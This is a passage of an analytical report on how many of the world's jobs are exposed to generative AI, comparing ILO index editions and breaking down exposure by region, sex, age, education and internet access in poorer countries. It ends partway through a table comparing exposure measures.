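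About a quarter of the exposed jobs are in high-income countries, which have 18% of the world's workers. Almost all the rest are in middle-income countries. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, probably have more jobs than high-income countries even at the highest level of exposure. A smaller share of their workers hold such jobs, but they have twice as many workers.

Exposed jobs in high-income countries are much more likely to be ones in which AI could do most of the tasks. Just over half are in Gradients 3 and 4, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries.

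### Exposed jobs by region

The regional shares show the same pattern more clearly.

| Region | Gradient 1 | Gradient 2 | Gradient 3 | Gradient 4 | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 6.5% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 31.7% |
| Americas | 7.9% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 28.8% |
| Arab States | 7.5% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 24.9% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 22.0% |
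| Africa | 6.1% | 11.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 19.2% |

Gradients 1 and 2 together make up 15.8% to 17.3% of employment in every region. Africa's share, 17.1%, is slightly higher than that of Europe and Central Asia. Almost all the variation between regions is in Gradients 3 and 4, which range from 2.1% of employment in Africa to 15.2% in Europe and Central Asia. Clerical and specialised digital jobs, which are concentrated at the top of the scale, are much scarcer in poorer regions. Jobs that mix exposed and unexposed tasks are common everywhere. According to Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, many of these jobs in low- and lower-middle-income countries are drivers' jobs.

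The bank counts 442 million exposed jobs in Asia and the Pacific, or 22% of the region's employment. This implies that the region has about 2 billion workers, 57% of the world total. It has a slightly smaller share of the world's exposed jobs, 53%, because the percentage of its jobs that are exposed is below the world average. The other four regions have about 396 million exposed jobs combined.

Asia and the Pacific has 2 billion workers, and only about one in 32 has a job at the highest level of exposure. That comes to about 62 million jobs, more than half of the 116 million at that level worldwide.

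The ILO–World Bank paper has a nearly identical number, 441.8 million, but that is the number of jobs in Gradients 1 and 2 across all regions, in the countries the paper covers. It leaves out the two higher gradients. The resemblance appears to be a coincidence.

### Two editions in one set of charts

The bank's figures for augmentation and automation potential, 427 million and 75 million jobs, come from the 2023 index. The smaller workforce behind the income-group calculation also suggests this, and a chart that Gmyrek and colleagues produced with that index confirms it, with the same global counts and the same breakdown by income. Those figures use employment in 2021. A note beneath the bank's version of the chart says that it is based on detailed data for 59 countries, but those data were only the first step of the 2023 procedure, and the global counts also include estimates for the other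 130 countries.

A third chart in the Institute's report, which compares exposure across broad occupational groups, probably also comes from the 2023 index. It has the same note about 59 countries, and its exposure bands (very low, low, medium and high) are those of the 2023 index. The 2025 index uses gradients instead.

Lichtenberg and the bank both cited the 840 million figure alongside the 13% and 2.3% shares without saying that they come from different editions. The two shares, from the older edition, add up to only 15.3% of employment, and they cover 336 million fewer jobs than the newer edition's total.

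The difference in workforces explains only a small part of this gap. Applying the 2025 shares to the 2021 workforce would give a total of about 782 million, still 280 million more than the two older classes combined. The gap exists mainly because the older chart omits "the big unknown", the occupations that the 2023 rules left unclassified.

The size of that group is uncertain. The text of the journal article gives it as 16.2% of world employment, or 553 million workers, but the chart beside the text shows 9.1%, or 299 million. The article does not explain the difference. The higher figure does not seem to be a misprint, because slides that Gmyrek and colleagues prepared for a session at the International Monetary Fund also describe an additional 16% of employment where automation and augmentation meet.

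The chart's figures of 299 million jobs and 9.1% imply a workforce of about 3.29 billion, the same as for the automation and augmentation classes. The text's figures of 553 million and 16.2% imply 3.41 billion, which suggests that the authors calculated them separately, perhaps with employment data for a later year. A workforce only 4% larger cannot explain the much higher share, so the authors probably also defined the group differently. Most likely, they revised the estimate without replacing the old chart, but they do not say so.

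The choice of figure affects any comparison between the 2023 and 2025 indexes. With the lower figure, the three 2023 classes cover 24.4% of employment, almost the same as the 23.8% exposed in 2025. The revision would then have reclassified exposed jobs but hardly changed their total. With the higher figure, the 2023 classes cover about 31.5%, and the revision would have reduced the total considerably. The similarity between the lower figure's share and the 2025 share could also be a coincidence, because the ILO scored different tasks and used different rules each time.

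### Which figure to use

Each of the published figures is a reasonable answer to a particular question.

| Question | Figure | Index |
|---|---|---|
| How many people work in occupations that generative AI could noticeably affect? | 838 million (23.8%) | 2025 |
| How many work in occupations with a higher risk of automation? | 264 million (7.5%), Gradients 3 and 4 | 2025 |
| How many work in occupations where AI could do most tasks, with few exceptions? | 116 million (3.3%), Gradient 4 | 2025 |
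| How many did the GPT-4 scores of 2023 place in the automation class? | 75 million (2.3%) | 2023 |
| How many did they place in the augmentation class? | 427 million (13%) | 2023 |

The 116 million jobs in Gradient 4 of the 2025 index are the closest equivalent to the older estimate of 75 million. Only about 5 or 6 million of the increase comes from the larger workforce. The rest comes from a rise in the share of employment from 2.3% to 3.3%, but because the method also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of that rise reflects better AI.

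The bank's economists relied on the older figures when they wrote, in the April report that Lichtenberg quoted, that generative AI "will primarily augment rather than replace workers". In the 2023 index, jobs with augmentation potential outnumber those with automation potential by nearly six to one. The 2025 index gives a similar ratio if only Gradient 4 counts as at risk of automation, with 116 million jobs in that level and 722 million in the other exposed levels. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler instead group Gradients 3 and 4 together as the jobs with higher automation risk, which lowers the ratio to about two to one, or 574 million against 264 million. In high-income countries, the two higher levels account for slightly more employment than the two lower ones, 17.1% against 16.4%.

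## Why women, young workers and the highly educated are more exposed

Bank of America's economists see younger workers, women and the highly educated as especially exposed, facing what Lichtenberg calls "the greatest disruption risk" in Fortune. The data support this for women and the highly educated, although women and men differ mostly at the upper exposure levels. The evidence is weaker for young workers. They are more likely than older workers to be in jobs at risk of automation, but that risk peaks between ages 26 and 35, and jobs that AI could augment become more common with age.

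Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so these differences come entirely from which jobs each group holds. A hypothetical company with 100 women and 100 men shows how such a gap can arise.

| Occupation | Exposure level | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | Gradient 4 (highest) | 20 | 5 |
| Sales assistants | Gradient 1 (low) | 30 | 20 |
| Warehouse workers | Not Exposed | 50 | 75 |

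Half of the women and a quarter of the men work in exposed occupations. The women are four times as likely as the men to work in occupations at the highest level of exposure. If five female clerks swapped jobs with five male warehouse workers, the shares at that level would become 15% of the women and 10% of the men, without any change in AI.

The index would rate the women in this company as more exposed even if the male clerks did nearly all the data entry.

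### Figures by sex, age and education

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler give the most detailed breakdown, combining the 2025 index with household surveys from 49 countries that account for 43% of the world's employment. The surveys do not include China and cover only about a quarter of employment in upper-middle-income countries.

The researchers also ran a regression on almost 1.4 million workers to estimate how sex, age, schooling, economic sector and living in a town are each related to exposure when the other four are the same. The ratios in the table below are the exponentials of some of the published coefficients. The 1.19 in the first row means that the ratio of workers in Gradients 1 and 2 to workers with little or no exposure is 19% higher among women than among similar men.

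| Comparison | Gradients 1 and 2 (leaning towards augmentation) | Gradients 3 and 4 (higher automation risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.19 | 2.35 |
| Ages 26–35, compared with 16–25 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Ages 36–45, compared with 16–25 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| Ages 46–55, compared with 16–25 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Ages 56–65, compared with 16–25 | 1.53 | 0.81 |
| Tertiary education, compared with secondary | 1.63 | 2.97 |

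The results may depend heavily on a few countries. The surveys range from about 2,100 people in Portugal to nearly 783,000 in Mexico, and the characteristics listed for the regression do not include the worker's country.

### Women and clerical work

Worldwide, 4.7% of women's jobs are at the highest exposure level, compared with 2.4% of men's, according to UN News. In high-income countries the figure for women is 9.6%, nearly three times the share for men.

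Men still hold many of the jobs in Gradient 4, because more men than women are in work. The worldwide shares of women's and men's jobs in Gradient 4 average to the overall 3.3% only if women hold about 39% of all jobs. On that basis, women hold about 65 million of the 116 million Gradient 4 jobs and men about 51 million.

Women are more exposed than men mainly because they hold a large share of clerical jobs. An ILO brief of March 2026, *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*, mentions secretaries, receptionists, payroll clerks and accounting assistants. Gmyrek and colleagues reported that in the 2023 index, GPT-4 rated 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed, while no other major occupational group had more than 4%. Men more often work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades, where generative AI can do little.

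The brief also reports that about 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed, against 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16% and 3%. The share in the lower categories is therefore 13% for both groups, so the whole difference lies in the highest categories. These percentages count every occupation equally, however many people work in it, but the regression, which counts workers, shows a similar pattern. Women are only slightly more likely than similar men to be in Gradients 1 and 2, but more than twice as likely to be in Gradients 3 and 4.

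Before adjusting for education and sector, 17% of women and about 11% of men in high-income countries work in Gradients 3 and 4. In upper-middle-income countries, the shares are 10% and 6%. The gap is larger after the adjustment, which suggests that it comes from the different jobs women and men do within industries, rather than from women having more schooling or working in more exposed industries. A building company, for example, may employ mostly men on its sites and mostly women in its office.

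The gap was already visible in the 2023 index, which put 3.7% of women's jobs and 1.4% of men's in the automation class. That 2.3-percentage-point difference is the same as in Gradient 4, the highest level of the 2025 index. But women's share was 2.6 times men's in 2023 and about twice men's in 2025. One possible reason is that Gradient 4 also includes specialised digital occupations, in which men may be better represented than in clerical work.

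The Bank of America Institute adds that administrative jobs are more digitised in richer countries, which raises women's exposure further. Digitisation may well affect how quickly employers there can automate clerical work, but it cannot explain much of the measured gap, because each occupation has the same score in every country. The simpler explanation is that richer countries have more clerical jobs.

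Women are more exposed than men in 88% of the countries in the ILO's brief, which covers 84 countries according to OHS Reps' *ILO Report*. In Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines, more than 40% of women's employment is exposed. The ILO's announcement of the brief put exposure in high-income countries at 41% of jobs, compared with 34% in the ILO's 2025 estimate. The announcement does not explain the difference, but 41% would be plausible for women alone.

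In low-income countries, fewer than 3% of either sex work in Gradients 3 and 4. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler warn that these countries could still suffer a loss that an index of existing jobs cannot measure. Office work gave many women in today's rich countries their first route into paid employment. If AI does that work before poorer countries develop large numbers of office jobs, many may never exist. The researchers call this the "white-collar bypass". The concern is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about how these economies will grow, and the exposure figures cannot confirm it.

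### Younger workers

The Bank of America Institute gives no figure for young workers. It says their jobs are more automatable and they start using AI tools earlier. It thinks this early use makes them both more vulnerable and more likely to benefit.

Early use of AI may affect what happens to young workers, but it doesn't change their exposure as the ILO measures it, which is based on occupation. A 23-year-old accountant who uses a chatbot all day has the same score as a 60-year-old accountant who has never tried one. Similarly, the Institute says older workers are less exposed because their jobs rely more on experience and dealing with people, but this can lower their measured exposure only if they work in different occupations from younger people.

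Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler find a large age gap in upper-middle-income countries, where 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are in Gradients 3 and 4, about 2.4 times the 4.3% share among those aged 56 to 65. The gap is smaller in the regression, which compares workers with similar education in the same sector and gives those aged 26 to 35 a ratio about 1.5 times that of the oldest group. The comparison is rough because the regression pools countries at different income levels, but it suggests that much of the gap has little to do with age itself. Older workers in these countries probably had less schooling on average and more often work in agriculture, where exposure is minimal.

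The regression also shows that automation risk is highest for workers aged 26 to 35. Those aged 16 to 25 face about the same risk as those aged 36 to 45. For Gradients 1 and 2, however, exposure is lowest in the youngest group and rises steadily with age.

As a result, older workers can be more exposed overall than similar younger workers, even though fewer of them are in jobs at risk of automation. Suppose that for every 100 workers aged 16 to 25 with little or no exposure, there are 20 in Gradients 1 and 2 and 10 in Gradients 3 and 4. By the ratios in the table, similar workers aged 56 to 65 would have about 31 in Gradients 1 and 2 and eight in Gradients 3 and 4, for a total of 39 instead of 30. The bank's description of young workers as more exposed therefore fits Gradients 3 and 4 much better than it fits overall exposure.

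The ILO's youth employment report of August 2026 put 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 in the categories most exposed to AI, according to the summary in Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026* (2026). The summary does not define "most exposed", and the definition greatly affects how the figure compares with the ILO's 2025 figures for workers of all ages.

| | Ages 15–29, "most exposed" | All ages, Gradient 4 | All ages, Gradients 3 and 4 |
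|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6.1% | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| High-income countries | 14.3% | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

People under 30 are about twice as exposed as the average worker if the youth figure covers only Gradient 4, but slightly less exposed than average if it covers Gradients 3 and 4. The second reading seems more likely. Under the first, the share of young workers in Gradient 4 in high-income countries would be well above the 9.6% for women, and the other age data show no sign of so large a gap. The second reading also fits the regression, since many people aged 15 to 25 have not yet reached the age at which automation risk peaks. Many of them probably work in shops, restaurants and manual jobs before moving into offices.

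The ILO's report also gives an example in which 5.6 million young people would become unemployed or have to change jobs if automation eliminated a tenth of the most exposed jobs, according to Kanth (2026), in *ILO: Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*. This implies that about 56 million young people hold such jobs. The tenth is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast.

None of these percentages includes people looking for their first job, because the index counts only those already employed. If an employer kept all its junior analysts but stopped hiring new ones, the measured exposure of young workers might even fall. Dawn's *Trade and AI cloud job outlook* reports that the ILO warned in January 2026 that AI could make it harder for educated young people in high-income countries to find a first job in a high-skill occupation. According to Altiorem's summary of the August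 report, employers increasingly demand experience even for entry-level posts. In occupations exposed to AI, more than half of the new skills they ask for are usually associated with experienced workers.

Whether AI has already reduced young people's employment is disputed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites payroll data showing a 19% employment shortfall among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) finds no evidence that AI is currently the cause of young people's weaker outcomes.

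### People with higher education

Exposure rises with education in every group of countries that Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler studied. Among people with tertiary education, 32.5% are in exposed occupations in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income countries. This group includes people who started a course but did not finish it, although the researchers call them all college graduates.

These shares are remarkably close, given that about 15% of all workers in low-income countries and 32% in high-income countries are exposed by the same researchers' wider estimate. Graduates are therefore only slightly more exposed than the average worker in high-income countries, but more than twice as exposed in low-income countries. Graduates do fairly similar jobs in both, while the rest of the workforce differs much more because far more people in poorer countries work in farming and other manual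 jobs.

The bank expects AI mainly to automate clerical work and mainly to augment professional and managerial work. In low-income countries, most exposed graduates are in jobs that lean towards augmentation, but about two in five are not. Gradients 1 and 2 contain 19.3% of graduates in these countries, and Gradients 3 and 4 contain 13.2%. In the ILO's global estimate, only about one in ten exposed workers of all education levels in these countries is in Gradients 3 and 4.

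The regression also shows that education raises the risk of automation more than the chance of augmentation. Compared with similar workers who have secondary education, those with tertiary education have 1.63 times the ratio for Gradients 1 and 2 and almost three times the ratio for Gradients 3 and 4. Their ratio for Gradients 3 and 4 is more than 100 times that of people who never went to school, presumably because almost nobody without schooling works in an office.

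Some graduates work as clerks, but others work in highly paid professions that the index also rates as automatable. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler mention IT and business administration professionals, many of whom are in Gradients 3 and 4. A degree often leads to work with text, data or code, which generative AI handles well. The bank's claim about the highly educated therefore holds at both lower and upper levels of exposure, and more strongly at the upper levels.

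Exposure also tends to rise with household income. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households are exposed, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. The gap is much smaller in Chile, where richer and poorer households have more similar jobs. In the 16 Latin American and West African countries with suitable income or spending data, exposed occupations that pay below the median, such as drivers and sales workers, are mostly in Gradient 1.

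### Which exposed workers could change jobs

The same exposure can lead to very different outcomes for a well-paid software specialist and a secretary with few savings. An employer might automate neither job, but if both people were laid off, the specialist would probably have more time to look for work and more job options.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measured this difference across 356 US occupations that employ nearly 96% of the workforce. They built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers in an occupation could manage having to change jobs, and compared it with a measure of AI exposure. The index takes account of workers' savings, age, transferable skills and access to other work.

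Workers in more exposed occupations generally had a greater capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million, or 71%, were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, much as one would expect if exposure rises with education and income. The phrase "greatest disruption risk" is therefore less apt for graduates, who may still be able to find another job even if their work changes a great deal.

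The exceptions are mostly clerical and administrative workers. Manning and Aguirre counted 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workforce they studied, in occupations with high exposure and low adaptive capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared web designers with secretaries. Both are highly exposed, but secretaries are among the workers least able to adapt.

Women make up 86% of this vulnerable group, or about 5.2 million people, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The gender gap is therefore more worrying than the ILO's percentages alone suggest, at least in the United States. Women are more exposed to automation because many do clerical work, and displaced clerical workers would also have the most trouble finding other work.

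Older workers are less exposed to automation on average, but Manning and colleagues list advanced age among the reasons workers may struggle to change jobs. A secretary's job has the same exposure score whether she is 30 or 58, but at 58 she would probably find it harder to replace. Young workers as a group may face more automation and still recover from it more easily, if employers are hiring.

Like the exposure score, adaptive capacity is an average for an occupation, so a secretary with large savings gets the same rating as one with none. The estimates also cover only the United States and define high exposure as the top quarter of the workforce, so the counts cannot be compared directly with the ILO's gradients. Workers' capacity to change jobs also depends on the rest of the economy. A web designer's skills might transfer well to marketing or software, but those fields are exposed too.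 If employers in all of them cut jobs at once, past job changes would be a poor guide to how easily designers could find new work.

A study of Dutch workers between 2010 and 2016, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that those who lost their jobs because of automation lost about 9% of a year's pay over five years, or roughly one month's wages. State benefits replaced only part of the lost wages, even though the Netherlands has fairly strong unemployment insurance. The study predates generative AI, but it suggests that workers with less insurance and fewer local jobs could lose considerably more.

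## How internet access and job content change the estimate in poorer countries

The 838 million count uses the same exposure score for a shop assistant in Guinea-Bissau as for one in Poland, although the Polish assistant almost certainly has internet access and the one in Guinea-Bissau almost certainly does not. The two may also do different work. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler examine both differences in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a background study for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Their main argument is that poorer countries may lose some jobs to AI before other workers there become more productive with it.

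### Exposure before any adjustment

The study begins with the share of employment exposed to AI in 135 countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announced the development report, gives this share for two groups of countries.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
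| Open to augmentation | 16.2% | 18.7% |

The share of jobs open to automation is more than three times as high in high-income countries as in developing countries, but the share that AI could augment is only slightly higher. On these figures alone, developing countries would have nearly the same potential gain with much less risk.

The figures for the poorest countries are uncertain even at this stage. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler do not explain why their exposed share for low-income countries, about 15%, is higher than the ILO's 11%. The difference may come from how they match countries that lack detailed surveys, or from how they average across countries. If the 15% is a simple average, Ethiopia counts as much as Guinea-Bissau, although it has one of the largest workforces in the low-income group. At most 10% of Ethiopia's jobs are exposed, so weighting by employment would probably lower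 the figure.

### Who is online

To account for internet access, the researchers used their household surveys from 49 countries. In 31 of these countries, the surveys record whether people have internet access. For the other 18, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each worker's probability of being online. They fitted the model to the countries with data, using each person's sex, age, education, occupation and industry, together with national figures such as access to electricity and the number of mobile subscriptions. When they checked the model's predictions against actual survey answers, 83% were correct.

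They used these probabilities to divide exposed employment in two. If *E* is the exposed share of a group of workers and *p* is their probability of having internet access, then:

- **Exposed and online:** *E* × *p*
- **Exposed and offline:** *E* × (1 − *p*)

If 20% of a group is exposed and each member has a 70% chance of being online, 14% of the group counts as exposed and online, and 6% as exposed and offline.

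The results vary enormously between jobs and countries.

| Group of workers | Share with internet access |
|---|---|
| Shop assistants in Poland | Nearly all |
| Shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau | 4.3% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers in Guinea-Bissau | 7.8% |
| All exposed workers in Mali | 10% |
| Graduates at risk of automation in low-income countries | 72% |
| Finance and business services workers in low-income countries | Just over two-thirds |

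In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so 1.2% of all workers have exposed jobs and could use the technology. In Switzerland and Singapore, the figure is about one in three. Shop assistants are nearly as common in Guinea-Bissau as in Poland, but those with internet access make up about 0.2% of the workforce in Guinea-Bissau and about 30 times that share in Poland.

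The researchers count 441.8 million jobs in Gradients 1 and 2, of which 66.9 million, or 15%, have no internet access. The percentage is safer to use than the counts. The 49 countries have 43% of world employment, or about 1.5 billion workers, so 441.8 million jobs would be 29% of their total. The researchers find a share of only 17% in their wider sample of 135 countries, and they do not explain the difference.

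The 15% gap may seem small beside the examples from West Africa because most jobs in Gradients 1 and 2 are in better-connected countries. The authors think the true gap is significantly larger, since many low-income countries have no good data. Their earlier regional study, the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, found a much bigger obstacle when it applied a stricter test, access to basic digital technology at work. Gaps in digital access hold back up to half of the jobs in that region that could become more productive, or about 17 million.

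The newer study uses a looser measure of internet access. Its Latin American and West African surveys record whether a household has an internet connection, while the survey it uses for richer countries records a person's own use outside work. Neither measure shows whether a worker has a fast connection or a suitable device on the job. A market trader who shares a phone with three relatives might still count as connected.

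Another weakness is that the study uses a model to estimate internet access in some countries, including India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. These are the only South Asian countries in the sample, so the study has no direct data on access anywhere in the region. The model uses occupation to predict access, so it partly assumes that an Indian clerk is more likely to be online than an Indian driver because this is true elsewhere. That assumption is probably right, but the Indian figures are not separate evidence for it.

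### Whether disruption would come first

An accounts clerk in a poor country probably already works with digital documents in a connected office, so the employer could start automating the work fairly soon. A shop assistant might benefit from AI that tracks stock or answers customers' questions, but would first need an internet connection. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler call this pattern "no buffer, big bottlenecks" because poor internet access does not protect the jobs most open to automation but does delay the gains in other jobs.

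The comparison is imperfect because the 72% figure is for university and college graduates, who are more likely than other people to be online whatever their job. It does not show that clerks without degrees are equally well connected. Fewer than 3% of workers in low-income countries are in Gradients 3 and 4, but the authors are concerned because these are often some of the best jobs available and governments there have less money to support people who lose them.

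Even with internet access, automation may be slower where wages are low. An employer saves little by replacing a low-paid clerk, and the software may cost as much as it would in a rich country. The study adjusts only for internet access, so it leaves out the effect of wages.

So far, the evidence supports the delay in gains better than the early disruption. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. This gap is 36-fold, while exposure differs only about threefold. The estimates may overstate use in rich countries because they count internet addresses, and people there own more devices. Lack of internet access cannot explain the gap, because both percentages cover only people already online. The World Bank attributes it to firms and people in developing countries being less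 ready to use AI productively.

An experiment in Kenya suggests how much this readiness matters. Small business owners received advice from an AI assistant through WhatsApp, so all of them had a connection. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but weaker ones did worse. Owners of the weaker businesses more often followed generic advice that did not suit them, while owners of the stronger ones questioned the assistant until they got more specific advice.

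Some workers, however, could benefit without the access that the study measures. The World Bank favours "small AI", low-cost tools that people can reach by text message or voice call on a basic phone. In a World Bank survey, 21% of Nigerian firms that keep mainly handwritten records already used AI in some form, mostly through chatbots on mobile phones. But these were formal businesses with at least five workers, whereas more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

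Signs of disruption are less consistent in poorer countries. A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, cited by the World Bank, found that after ChatGPT's release, openings for the work AI can most easily replace fell in high-income countries. Elsewhere the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest for it to replace. This is consistent with early losses among a small group of workers with good internet access.

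Workers in poorer countries can also lose work if employers in rich countries outsource less. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite a study by Betai and Chen of a large online freelance marketplace, where the number of positions outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% on average after ChatGPT's launch, and the value of the contracts fell by 48%. The World Bank calls the wider evidence mixed, because other research found no measurable effect on outsourcing or suggested that AI could increase it.

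### Different work under the same job title

The second part of the study examines whether people in the same occupation do the same work everywhere. It combines two surveys that ask workers about their jobs. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) supplies data for 31 mostly richer countries, and the World Bank's STEP programme for 15 low- and middle-income ones.

The researchers were most interested in non-routine analytical tasks, which generative AI is best suited to assist. They measured these by combining how often workers read eight kinds of material, including emails, manuals, invoices and diagrams, with how often they face problems that take at least half an hour to solve. They also measured computer use, non-routine dealings with people and routine manual work.

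The surveys are hard to compare directly. PIAAC asks how often people do something, while STEP mostly asks whether they do it at all. In the STEP countries, an average of 38% of people gave no answer to the questions about reading. The two surveys do have identical questions about using a computer at work, which almost everyone answered, so the researchers used those as a bridge. In the PIAAC data, they estimated how each kind of task varies with computer use:

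*Task score* = α + β × *computer use*

They then put the STEP workers' answers about computers into the same equation, so a low analytical score for workers in Ghana or Kenya comes from their low computer use, converted by a formula estimated mainly in richer countries. Someone who solves difficult problems on paper would score too low. The economists who devised the method found that its results correlate strongly with scores made from STEP's own task questions. This supports the method's ranking of jobs by how much analysis they involve more than its estimate of the exact gap between countries.

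In high-income countries, analytical work increases from exposure Gradient 1 to Gradient 3. In middle-income countries, it starts lower and rises much less, and people at every exposure level do more routine manual work. An office manager in a rich country might spend the morning comparing suppliers in a spreadsheet, while one in a poorer country files paper invoices and supervises deliveries. AI could help the first manager much more than the second.

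Differences among richer countries are smaller. In the seven PIAAC countries with data on detailed occupations (Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain), the mix of tasks changes with exposure in a similar way, although Chilean workers report considerably more non-routine dealings with people. One set of scores therefore seems reasonable for most of Europe, and the Polish task list behind the index is unlikely to distort the results much there.

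To cover all 46 countries, the researchers had to use broader occupational groups. For example, they treated human resources, sales and finance managers as doing the same mix of tasks. Some of the difference that the paper attributes to variation within occupations may therefore come from people in the same group holding different jobs.

The age of the surveys probably exaggerates the gap. The STEP data were collected from 2012 to 2016, while some of the PIAAC data are from 2023, and computer use rose between rounds of both surveys. STEP's focus on towns probably understates the gap, since rural workers are likely to use computers even less. The results cover only high-income, upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries, so applying them to the poorest countries, such as Mali, is plausible but goes beyond the data.

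### How the adjustment changes exposure scores

To let an occupation's score vary between countries, the researchers estimated how exposure relates to the four kinds of work across all 46 countries:

*Exposure* = *f*₁(*computer use*) + *f*₂(*routine manual*) + *f*₃(*non-routine analytical*) + *f*₄(*non-routine interpersonal*) + *error*

Each *f* is a curve fitted to the data, so exposure can rise quickly with computer use at first and then level off. The researchers used the fitted equation to predict a new score for each group of occupations in each country, then averaged these scores, weighted by employment, to get a national score.

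Suppose the index gives a group of office workers a score of 0.50 in every country. In one country they use computers constantly and do a lot of analysis, and workers with that mix of tasks typically belong to occupations scoring 0.55. In another they do more physical work, typical of occupations scoring 0.40. The adjustment changes their score to 0.55 in the first country and 0.40 in the second.

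After this change, exposure rises much more steeply with national income. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall significantly in the country ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. The paper charts the new scores but does not report an average fall for developing countries. The adjustment changes only the mean scores, and the gradients also depend on task variability, so the authors chose not to sort occupations again. The paper therefore gives no adjusted version of the 15% for low-income countries or of the 838 million jobs.

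The method is also better at comparing countries than at correcting the world total. The researchers fitted the equation to the original scores, so its predictions should have roughly the same average across the 46 countries as those scores, with lower exposure in some countries balanced by higher exposure in others. The paper concludes that standard measures "systematically overestimate" the effect of generative AI in developing countries. The adjustment supports this mainly in a relative sense, because it shows that the index understates the difference between richer and poorer countries.

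The task results also complicate the argument about early disruption. If people in exposed occupations in poorer countries use computers less and do more physical work, employers there should find those jobs harder to automate, and workers should find AI less useful. The most digital offices might still automate quickly, but an average clerk in a lower-middle-income country may be safer for now than a high exposure score and an internet connection suggest.

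In January 2026, a World Bank reviewer reran Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler's code and reproduced every chart and table of results. This rules out most simple calculation errors but does not test the choices behind the model. Some of the survey data are restricted, so outside researchers would need permission to repeat the whole analysis.

### Clerical jobs that may never exist

Both adjustments apply only to existing jobs, so they don't cover the "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries may never create some clerical jobs if AI can do much of the paperwork by the time their companies grow.

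This has been compared to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment starts to shrink while a country is still fairly poor. Ordinary employment figures might miss the clerical version, because the number of clerical jobs could still be rising. The ILO estimates that 0.5% of jobs in low-income countries are in Gradient 4, compared with 6.2% in high-income countries. A low-income country with 10 million workers would have about 50,000 such jobs now and 620,000 if it came to resemble today's rich countries. If AI halved the second number, the country would still gain 260,000 of these jobs. Nobody would have been laid off, but the country would have 310,000 fewer of these jobs than it would have had without AI.

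According to the World Bank, the sectors most exposed to AI in low- and middle-income countries increased their share of employment by 2.5 percentage points over about a decade, while the share of the least exposed sectors fell by 4.2 points. In Kenya, highly exposed services such as finance and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Most of these data come from before generative AI was widely available, so they indicate what countries could lose but don't measure any losses so far.

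The bypass remains a hypothesis, and the paper does not estimate how many jobs might be missing. Its weakest assumption is that nothing comparable would replace clerical work. The World Bank argues that AI could make it cheaper to start and run a business, which would help productive firms expand and hire for other roles. Even then, the new jobs might not suit the people who would have done clerical work. A growing delivery company, for example, might mostly hire drivers, whereas the ILO stresses that clerical posts have been a route to decent work for women and young people in particular.

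The problem could appear first in countries that already have too few jobs for educated young people. The World Bank points to parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment exceeds 25% to 30% in some countries. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to create skilled jobs by exporting services to foreign companies, and they could lose these jobs if those companies use AI instead.

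## How other exposure measures compare

Some well-known estimates of exposure are much higher than the ILO's 24%. In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in its study *Gen-AI* that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. For the United States, researchers using the same set of task ratings can get either 4% or 57% of workers in exposed occupations, depending on how they count tasks that need extra software.

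The estimates differ mostly because researchers define exposure differently and use different cutoffs for counting a job as exposed. They agree much more on the broad ranking of occupations, with office and professional work well above manual work.

Similar figures can also measure different things. *The impact of AI on labour markets* (European Training Foundation, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that about 25% of jobs in 16 European countries are highly exposed to automation by AI. The ILO's similar figure of 24% is for the whole world, and its share for Europe and Central Asia is 31.7%. The foundation's report also cites a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that automation could displace up to 800 million jobs by 2030. That is close to 838 million, but it counts jobs that could disappear and includes the effects of technologies other than AI.

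### Three ways to rate exposure

The ILO's 2026 brief on exposure measures groups them by where the judgement about AI comes from.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
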